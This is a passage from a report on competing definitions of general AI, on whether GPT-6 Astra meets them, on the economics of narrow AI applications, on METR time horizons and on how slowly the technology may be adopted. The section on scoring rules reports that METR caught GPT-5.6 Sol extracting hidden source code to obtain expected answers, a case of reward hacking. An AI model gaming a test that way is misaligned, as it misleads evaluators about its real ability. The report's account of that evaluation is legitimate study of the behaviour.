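In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the Go program AlphaGo as the grid's example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI". The general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". Aguilera Briones (2026), who compares rival definitions in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, writes that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by "AGI".

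Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid makes generality a yes-or-no property. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they instead propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. That seems better for systems such as coding agents, which the grid forces into one column or the other.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on how people's results on different mental tests correlate. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 points, and count a score of 100 per cent as AGI. Graders give the AI tasks adapted from human tests and award points for narrower skills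 within each ability. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and understanding other people's beliefs, and 1 each for planning and adaptation.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
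| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the score for storing new memories remained at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. They also acknowledge that weighting the areas equally is a choice. GPT-5 lost 7 points for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound, and it isn't obvious that a slow system is less general. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent someone highly proficient in every area tested. This is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests, since most graduates are not proficient in every area.

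In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (what it had before it started learning), its experience, and how far the tasks require it to generalise. By this definition, someone who plays chess well after fifty games has shown more intelligence than someone who needed a million games to play equally well. Chollet rejects skill as the measure of intelligence and calls it merely the output, because unlimited practice can produce high skill in a system that barely generalises.

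Aguilera Briones observes that several of these proposals measure different quantities. A system can therefore improve on one without improving on another.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted that month's claims. It meets the easiest definition of general intelligence and fails the hardest, but the evidence needed to judge it against most of the others doesn't exist.

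| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | No | "Every task" includes physical work |
| The charter of OpenAI | Can't be settled | Nobody has tested it on most paid work |
| Levels of AGI, "Emerging" | Yes | Weaker models had already reached this level |
| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Can't be settled | Existing tests cover too few abilities |
| A score of 100 per cent from Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Full marks require lasting memory of new experience |
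| Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency | Can't be settled | There is no pass mark |

Whether a model meets the charter's definition depends on which work counts. If physical jobs count, a model that works through a computer is unlikely to outperform people at most work. If only desk work counts, the best evidence would be employers replacing people with the model across many occupations and getting better results. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, a commentary on the launch, Bauschard (2026) credits Astra with major advances in using computers and learning quickly, but finds no public evidence that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

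The "Competent" level has a similar problem, since a grader would need results from most kinds of non-physical task and a fair sample of skilled adults for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels grid, reports that existing tests don't fully cover human cognition or provide robust comparisons with people.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, not Astra. A model whose weights stay fixed after release could get memory points only through long inputs or a searchable store of notes. They regard such workarounds as "capability contortions", which use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. A grader who accepted notes as memory would award more points, and careful graders could disagree about whether to accept them.

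Later evidence has most clearly changed the assessment of AI systems under Chollet's definition. Aguilera Briones, working from sources of 2024 and 2025, tested the claim that current systems were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a performance-based definition supported the claim, and Chollet's skill-acquisition approach did not. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and did the scoring. ARC-AGI-3, a test built on Chollet's ideas, puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

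The right score to use depends on whether that software counts as part of the system. Even the higher score doesn't measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because a full calculation would have to account for all of the model's training.

### The dispute of 2026

In spring 2026, Brockman said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI had arrived. R&D World reported that he expected AGI within a couple of years in a "jagged" form, able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer but with surprising weaknesses. At Astra's launch he welcomed people to "the AGI era", and he later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Bauschard interprets the launch remark as a claim about history, like dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone. His own verdict is "proto-AGI".

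Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had declared AGI achieved before Astra, using a much weaker standard. His example was an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app that goes viral and soon fades. He said 100,000 such agents would have zero chance of building a company like Nvidia. In September he said, "AGI has arrived". AGI Society notes that neither he nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

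Huang's example measures commercial success, which a narrow product can achieve on a large scale. Hendrycks and colleagues use the iPhone to make this point in response to reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit.

Marcus thinks the enthusiasts are mistaking imitation for understanding. In a 2022 definition quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he asked for flexible, general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The reliability requirement means that silly mistakes on easy tasks count against a system, however well it does on hard ones. Brockman also says that models still struggle with some very basic tasks, but he considers this compatible with AGI, whereas Marcus considers it a symptom of a structural fault. Marcus's examples,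 such as pictures with the wrong number of hands, come from a talk in October 2025, so they are weak evidence about Astra in particular.

Other researchers object on different grounds. Joscha Bach tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet and would learn much better than people do. Ben Goertzel, who championed the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, though it does them faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said in its September 2026 post on Astra's results that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

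Agüera y Arcas goes further than Brockman in the other direction. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In their view, a system that is general enough counts as AGI, regardless of how well it performs. If they are right, the forecast of decades of narrow AI had failed before Astra existed.

According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), an Anthropic researcher announced on 20 November that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk said that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One response in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks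 Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) was that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training before learning to drive.

In Chollet's terms, LeCun is comparing skill with experience, and his critic is pointing out that he left out the priors. Neither remark settles how much intellectual work the models can do. Even if mathematicians confirm an announced proof, it demonstrates great ability in only one field.

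Money also depends on how AGI is defined. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition determines when AGI is said to have arrived, which can affect company valuations and trigger or postpone regulation. OpenAI and Nvidia both benefit from the belief that AGI is here or close, and Marcus has argued against that belief for many years. This is a reason to ask for a definition first, though it doesn't make any of them wrong. People would still disagree about a lot even with a shared definition, since Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions.

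### Drexler's collection of services

All these definitions can suggest a single machine with a wide range of abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do bounded tasks and together cover nearly everything.

Translation is his main example of a bounded task. A translation system receives a text, produces another and stops. Broader knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering might help it translate better, but it would still be narrow in use because it would apply that knowledge only to translation.

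What makes the collection comprehensive is that some services develop new ones. Drexler divides that work into tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing a system, and upgrading it after users respond. He then argues that AI will gradually take over these tasks too:

1. Advances in AI will allow machines to automate and speed up all human tasks, step by step.
2. The parts of AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks.
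3. Therefore, advances in AI will allow machines to automate and speed up those parts as well.

Drexler's conclusion follows, but he assumes the first step as a hypothesis, and anyone who thinks today's methods fall short of general intelligence will reject it. He describes a form general intelligence could take but doesn't show that today's methods can produce it. In 2019 he expected fundamental innovations in architecture and training to depend on human insight for some time.

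In his workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence". He doesn't describe such a collection of services as a way to have decades of narrow AI that does almost everything without reaching general intelligence, though it might look like one. In a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference, he explained that he avoided the term AGI because people who use it usually mean an agent, a single system that pursues goals. In his framework, agents are one kind of product that the collection can supply.

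One reply is that a set of separate abilities doesn't amount to general intelligence unless something integrates them. Hendrycks and colleagues, writing about single models, emphasise that human abilities depend on one another. Following a film, for instance, requires sight, hearing and working memory at once. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. A hospital might have one service that reads scans, another that summarises notes and a third that checks prescriptions, and still need a doctor to notice when their results don't fit together.

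Drexler answers that some services can coordinate others. This works if the coordinator has enough knowledge of each field to generate the right questions and detect bad answers, but then much of the generality is in the coordinator. The objection about integration is therefore strong against a fixed catalogue of services, but weaker against a collection that can build missing connections on request.

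A separate objection to calling a collection of services generally intelligent is that it lacks agency. It waits for requests and has no projects of its own, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems. Autonomy matters a great deal for safety, which was Drexler's main concern, but it seems less important for deciding whether AI is narrow. An employee who works only on assigned projects is still generally intelligent. The employee does need to be able to complete long projects without constant instructions, and a collection of services might or might not have that ability.

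The practical difference between narrow AI and general intelligence is what people still have to do. A collection of AI services is a set of narrow tools, however impressive, if people must design each new service and fit the parts together. If they only have to describe what they want, the forecast of decades of narrow AI would hold only by changing the meaning of "narrow".

### The definition used from here on

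From here on, general intelligence means the ability to do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as an adult who is competent in that line of work. A single system may have this ability, or several may have it together. People may assign and check the work, but they may not supply missing skills or combine the systems' work themselves.

"Learn to do" also needs a limit. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". An extremely slow learner might meet that definition. In this report, to count as general, a system must learn a skill in a time that would be practical for an employer, without human developers building a new model for it.

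This definition leaves out physical labour, because otherwise a shortage of capable robots could keep AI "narrow" even after machines had taken over science, law and accountancy. It also leaves out adoption, which belongs to the pace premise. "Nearly all" remains vague, but a system that could not do or learn the work of several whole desk professions would clearly not qualify as general intelligence.

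The public evidence doesn't show that Astra meets this standard, but it doesn't rule this out in every respect. Forecasts that use stricter definitions need some adjustment. The survey median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence falls just after 2046, the earliest date compatible with the strong version of the forecast. But that median is for machines that can do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The researchers surveyed would presumably have given an earlier date for intellectual work alone.

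## What existing methods could still be used for

Nearly everyone accepts that existing methods could support more applications than have been built so far, but these could amount to a few hundred scientific tools or to most office work. Which is more likely depends on what it takes to turn a task into a working product.

### From a task to an application

Suppose a railway wants software that finds cracked rails in photographs from its inspection trains. Its engineers first have to define the task precisely, because "find dangerous cracks" is too vague to train on. They might have the software estimate the probability that an experienced inspector would order a repair.

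Next they need examples, in this case photographs paired with inspectors' decisions. For some tasks, a scoring rule can replace the examples. A developer who wants a model to write faster database queries can run each query and time it. But the rule has to measure the right thing, because a model can learn to raise its score without doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, and the final score depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

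The engineers then train a network, or adapt an existing one, and test it on photographs that were not used in training. *Deep Learning with Python* warns that answers from the test set must not leak into training, and that test data for forecasts should come from a later period than the training data. The network also has to beat a trivial rule. If one photograph in a thousand shows a crack, a program that always answers "no crack" is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

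After deployment, someone has to keep comparing the software's answers with later inspections, because a new camera or a snowy winter can make the photographs differ from the ones used in training.

A task is therefore within reach if there is enough data (or a sound scoring rule), if people can measure success, if they can tolerate the remaining errors, and if the value exceeds the cost. The last two conditions are connected:

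yearly gain = n × [p × v − (1 − p) × c − r] − m

Here n is the number of tasks a year, p the share the system gets right, v the value of a correct result, c the cost of a mistake, r the cost of running and checking each task, and m the yearly upkeep. The application is worth building if the gain over its lifetime exceeds the cost of building it.

The bracket is positive when p is greater than (c + r)/(v + c). If a correct result is worth $5, running costs are 50 cents and a mistake costs $20, the system has to be right more than 82 per cent of the time. If a mistake costs $500, that threshold rises to 99.1 per cent. A system with 95 per cent accuracy would make money in the first case and lose a lot in the second, unless somebody could find its mistakes cheaply.

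### How general-purpose models change the sums

Before general-purpose models, a firm usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Now it can often describe the task in ordinary language, with a few examples, and train the model further only if that doesn't work. This mainly reduces the cost of building the application, which matters most for uncommon tasks.

Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. At 95 per cent accuracy, with mistakes costing $20 each, the system in the example above gains $3.25 per task. If it costs $200,000 to build, lasts four years and needs $30,000 of upkeep a year, it has to handle about 24,600 tasks a year to break even. If a general-purpose model cuts the building cost to $8,000 and the annual upkeep to $4,500, the system breaks even at 2,000 tasks a year, a volume that far more kinds of task reach.

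A general-purpose model doesn't save much on defining the task, testing the result or monitoring it, so these become a larger share of the cost. It may also be more expensive to run. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue instead for a small general model that passes each part of a question to a more specialised one. They think large language models reason in depth only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise rules for checking each step. For other fields, they propose writing down the main facts and relationships in a form that software can check, generating practice problems from them, and training small models on those problems.

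This approach could extend AI to fields with little usable data, and it would save energy. But somebody has to build and maintain a checkable description of each field, so a large fixed cost remains in another form. AlphaGeometry, one of the examples of success, works in geometry, which has had precise rules for more than two thousand years.

### Protein structure

The best-known narrow applications, such as predicting protein structures, meet all these conditions unusually well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one structure can take months or years. Since 1971, biologists have deposited measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 by 2020. They also had a fair test in the CASP contest. Every two years, its organisers give out the sequences of proteins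 whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, so no team can have trained on the answers.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest. It begins by searching databases for related proteins in other species. Positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table of related sequences and another of the relationships between every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. Its last layers turn the result into coordinates for the atoms. The network then feeds its output back in and repeats the calculation several times.

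DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next-best method had a median error of 2.8. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, which makes errors easier to tolerate because biologists can check the doubtful parts.

DeepMind built much of AlphaFold 2 from standard deep-learning methods, including attention, gradient descent and hiding part of the input for the network to fill in. It also trained the network on its own most confident predictions for about 350,000 proteins without known structures. The new parts mostly dealt with geometry. For example, one kind of layer compares positions three at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

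In 2022 DeepMind and its partners expanded their public database to more than 200 million predicted protein structures. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and can also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers used a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, to replace the layers that positioned atoms in the previous version. They reported that AlphaFold 3 was at least 50 per cent better than existing methods at predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecule. But the diffusion model tended to predict orderly structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The developers reduced this problem by adding the previous version's predictions to the training data. AlphaFold 3 still predicts static structures, although real proteins move.

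In *AI in 2030*, a forecast commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI describes AI predictions of molecular structures and interactions as state of the art and expects them to keep improving. It also thinks AI is unlikely to lead to approved drugs by 2030 under current rules, because the drugs that could complete their trials by then are already in development. Large improvements in these predictions are worth less while the other steps in developing a drug remain slow.

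### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for each one. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It uses each prediction as input for the next, and forty of these steps produce a ten-day forecast. Nobody had to label the training data, because the archive already recorded the weather that followed each set of inputs.

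The developers trained the network on weather up to the end of 2017 and tested it on 2018. Its forecasts were more accurate than the main single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, heights and forecast lengths. The network produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

Most of GraphCast's parts were familiar. It is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, and researchers had already used such networks to simulate fluids. The developers' main contribution was to arrange the points in a mesh that covers the globe evenly at several scales, so that information can travel both short and long distances. They also trained the network on its own successive predictions, up to three days ahead, so that small errors would build up more slowly.

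GraphCast was trained to minimise average squared error, so when a storm could take either of two paths, its training favoured a blur between them. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, instead uses a diffusion model to generate many sharp forecasts that together show the range of possibilities. It beat ECMWF's own set of forecasts on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

Forecasting agencies have since adopted the approach. ECMWF began running its own machine-learned model alongside its physical one in February 2025 and added a version that produces multiple forecasts that July. In December 2025 the American weather agency NOAA introduced a model made by further training GraphCast on NOAA's own data. NOAA said the new model used less than 1 per cent of the computing its conventional model needed for a forecast, and that it predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better several days ahead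 but predicted their intensity less well.

These AI weather forecasting systems still depend on physical modeling. ECMWF created their training archive by fitting a physical model to past observations, and agencies use a similar process to work out the starting point for each new forecast.

Researchers in both fields had an accepted measure of success and a large public archive that had taken decades to build. Few other fields have either, so it is risky to treat these two cases as typical. They also qualify the stability premise. Although both applications stayed narrow, they replaced a central part of their design with a diffusion model, a new general method, within a few years of their first success.

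### The case for office work

If the reach premise extends to most office work, it would affect far more people. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made the strongest version of the argument that it does. Douglas said that even if algorithmic progress stopped, which neither of them thought had happened, existing algorithms were enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right kinds of data. Bricken expected this within five years, even if people had to feed every task to the model by hand.

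Their argument depends on three claims. Existing methods can learn a task from enough examples or a usable reward. Office work can supply both, because so much of it happens on screens. Companies spend so much on salaries that collecting the data would easily pay for itself. Douglas added that longer tasks can be easier to judge than short ones. It's hard to score each line of code in a website, but easy to see whether the site stays up and whether people like it.

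He conceded that some rewards come slowly, and that progress in biology, for example, partly depends on how fast cells grow. He was also less confident about physical work. Software engineers have left an enormous record of their work online, but nobody has recorded people's movements at work on anything like the same scale.

If Douglas and Bricken are right, AI could take over most office work without being generally intelligent, because people would still be supplying each missing skill. That would strongly support the reach premise. But if most of it happened in five years, it would not look much like decades of gradual narrow progress.

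Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed them, disagreed. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he estimated that less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. They could rewrite transcripts and pick out clips, but he rated the results five out of ten and still hired people. He thought the main reason was that the models didn't learn on the job.

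Patel later gave a reason related to cost in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that a network could easily be trained to do this. Patel agreed, but pointed out that the training would have to fit how her laboratory prepares slides, and that other laboratories and other small tasks in the same laboratory would each need different training.

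This is a good objection to comparing the cost of data with the total paid in salaries. Each application has to recover its own cost, and a small task in one laboratory may not justify building even a cheap one. One commenter replied that AI systems might eventually build the training environments themselves, with thousands of copies collecting data and finding gaps in their skills. That would greatly reduce the fixed cost, but current methods are not known to be able to do it.

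Neither side calculated its number. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because Patel agrees that many tasks will be automated and doubts only that whole jobs will be. He says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so even a tenth of their work would be worth more than a trillion. The reach premise can therefore hold even if Douglas and Bricken's forecast is wrong.

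Newer tests show that results depend heavily on how a task is set up. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long professional tasks in 11 fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12 per cent. No model completed any of the legal tasks. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per attempt, or about $430 per success. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9 per cent at $16.29 per attempt, or about $150 per success. These figures exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Safety filters lowered some of the scores, and the companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit from showing that models need more of it.

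In a different legal test, the model gets a detailed brief and has to find the relevant facts in several documents. OpenAI said that its new GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as a rival model from Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. This is OpenAI's claim about its own product, and it doesn't include the pass rate. But a law firm could probably automate work that comes with a clear brief well before it could leave an agent to run a case.

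### Reliability over many steps

The low scores on long tasks are partly due to compounding errors. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent per step, it falls to one half at 693 steps, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

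Most businesses need an agent to succeed more than half the time. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time can complete tasks of at most 22 steps with 80 per cent reliability, or 10 steps with 90 per cent. Two models that score almost equally on short questions can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they complete long tasks.

The calculation underestimates agents that notice their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1 per cent of its steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and it can handle 693 steps as well as a model that makes errors on only 0.1 per cent of its steps. This helps in applications with good automatic checks, such as a program's tests. Without such checks, a person has to read the work, which adds to the running cost.

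Testing a model several times on each question also shows how consistently it answers, which an average score does not. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard for the model, it would have to be right about 91 per cent of the time on each attempt. If it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its average would be only 62.5 per cent. The true average lies between these two figures. For a firm deciding which questions to hand over to the model, it matters whether the mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in certain questions.

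### What METR's time horizons show

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and measured how the agents' success rate fell as the human time increased. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours will probably succeed on half the tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes much faster. METR also observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for individual steps but had trouble stringing them together.

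METR (2026), in a March post on the statistics behind the measure, gives the curve that it fits to the results. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart.

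Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the model had the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its 80 per cent horizon would be about a third as long (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), or 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon. A manager who needed the work to be right four times out of five would therefore have found the model far less useful than one would expect from its 50 per cent horizon.

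The gap may be so large because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The agent fails at some short tasks, which lowers the 80 per cent horizon, and finds some long ones easy, which raises the 50 per cent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence for this. Of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

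This pattern suits narrow applications better than evenly spread failures would. A developer who can identify the tasks that the agent always completes can sell a dependable product for those tasks alone. The agent can also retry the tasks that it sometimes fails, if an automatic check can recognise a correct result. Retrying won't help with the third of tasks that it always fails, so even with unlimited attempts and a perfect check, it would complete only about two thirds of them all.

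But part of the gap comes from the way METR fits the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which pushes the 50 per cent horizon up and the 80 per cent horizon down. When the March analysis counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. The 80 per cent horizon went from about a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon to more than a fifth. In a separate test, a rough correction for errors in the estimated task lengths raised it to about a sixth. A mistake in METR's earlier fitting method also made every curve slightly too flat, and the figures for Opus 4.5 date from before the fix.

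The horizons are also uncertain because there are few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A 99 per cent horizon would be more relevant to work like payroll, but METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

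The 80 per cent figure has since risen a great deal. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, reproduces a version of METR's chart that puts it at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. But Naam argues that such figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Using data OpenAI and Google released about their own research staff, he estimates that models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

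Some of this difference is to be expected. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it timed were new to the project. An employee who already knows the code may finish the same work much faster, so it counts as a shorter task. Real tasks also depend on earlier conversations and on other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

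For narrow applications, a developer can often choose or reshape the task until it resembles METR's, with a clear request and a result that software can check. That is harder for work whose quality is a matter of judgement. METR included some of this work in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train such skills by trial and reward, because they can't quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one.

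## Why putting AI to use could take decades

The railway in the last section might get an accurate crack detector that costs little to run. The railway would still have to persuade inspectors to rely on the detector, decide who is responsible if it misses a crack, and reorganise the inspectors' work around it. The pace premise is that steps like these, repeated across the economy, will take decades.

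### From invention to reorganised work

The best-known case that putting AI to use could take decades is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing a method (such as the large language model), building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan splits adoption in two, because people can start using a product long before their employers reorganise work around it.

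| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product | An AI code editor | The gap between a capable model and a reliable product | Studies of how much it helps users |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps for themselves | Learning curves and safety concerns | Surveys |
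| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

A better model can shorten the product stage directly, because developers need fewer safeguards around it, but it helps much less with adaptation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of not modernising it are now obvious. Fortune (2025) reports a similar problem in companies, many of which add AI to existing workflows without deciding who is accountable for the output, so employees have to judge for themselves when they can safely rely on it.

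Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a workflow that weren't holding it back. A standard formula gives the effect on the whole job:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the total time that one step takes, and k is how many times faster AI makes that step. If drafting takes a quarter of the time spent on a legal case and AI makes drafting ten times faster, the case finishes only 1.29 times as fast. Instant drafting would raise that to 1.33.

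Software development seems to fit this pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users, and those steps may not have sped up nearly as much. If the steps in a release follow one another, these figures and the formula imply that writing code takes about 36 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough because 180 per cent is the top of a range.

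### Electricity in factories

Economists who expect AI to spread slowly through firms and daily use often compare it with the electric motor. Generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

According to David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in the United States in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts the share at 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used electric motors. The main gain in productivity also came late. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after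 the First World War.

Factories were slow to adopt electricity partly because it saved little on energy. Where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on cost, as Wengenroth (1993) explains in *How They Won the Market*, so motors needed another advantage. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one huge engine, through belts that turned at the same speed, and owners stacked the machines on several floors around it. Putting a motor on each machine let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. But that usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked.

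Electric motors took about 36 years from their first use in a factory to overtake steam. If AI took as long to reach the halfway point of its adoption, it would get there in 2048 counting from 2012, when deep learning began to dominate image recognition, or in 2058 counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, and AI has an advantage that motors lacked, since most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs.

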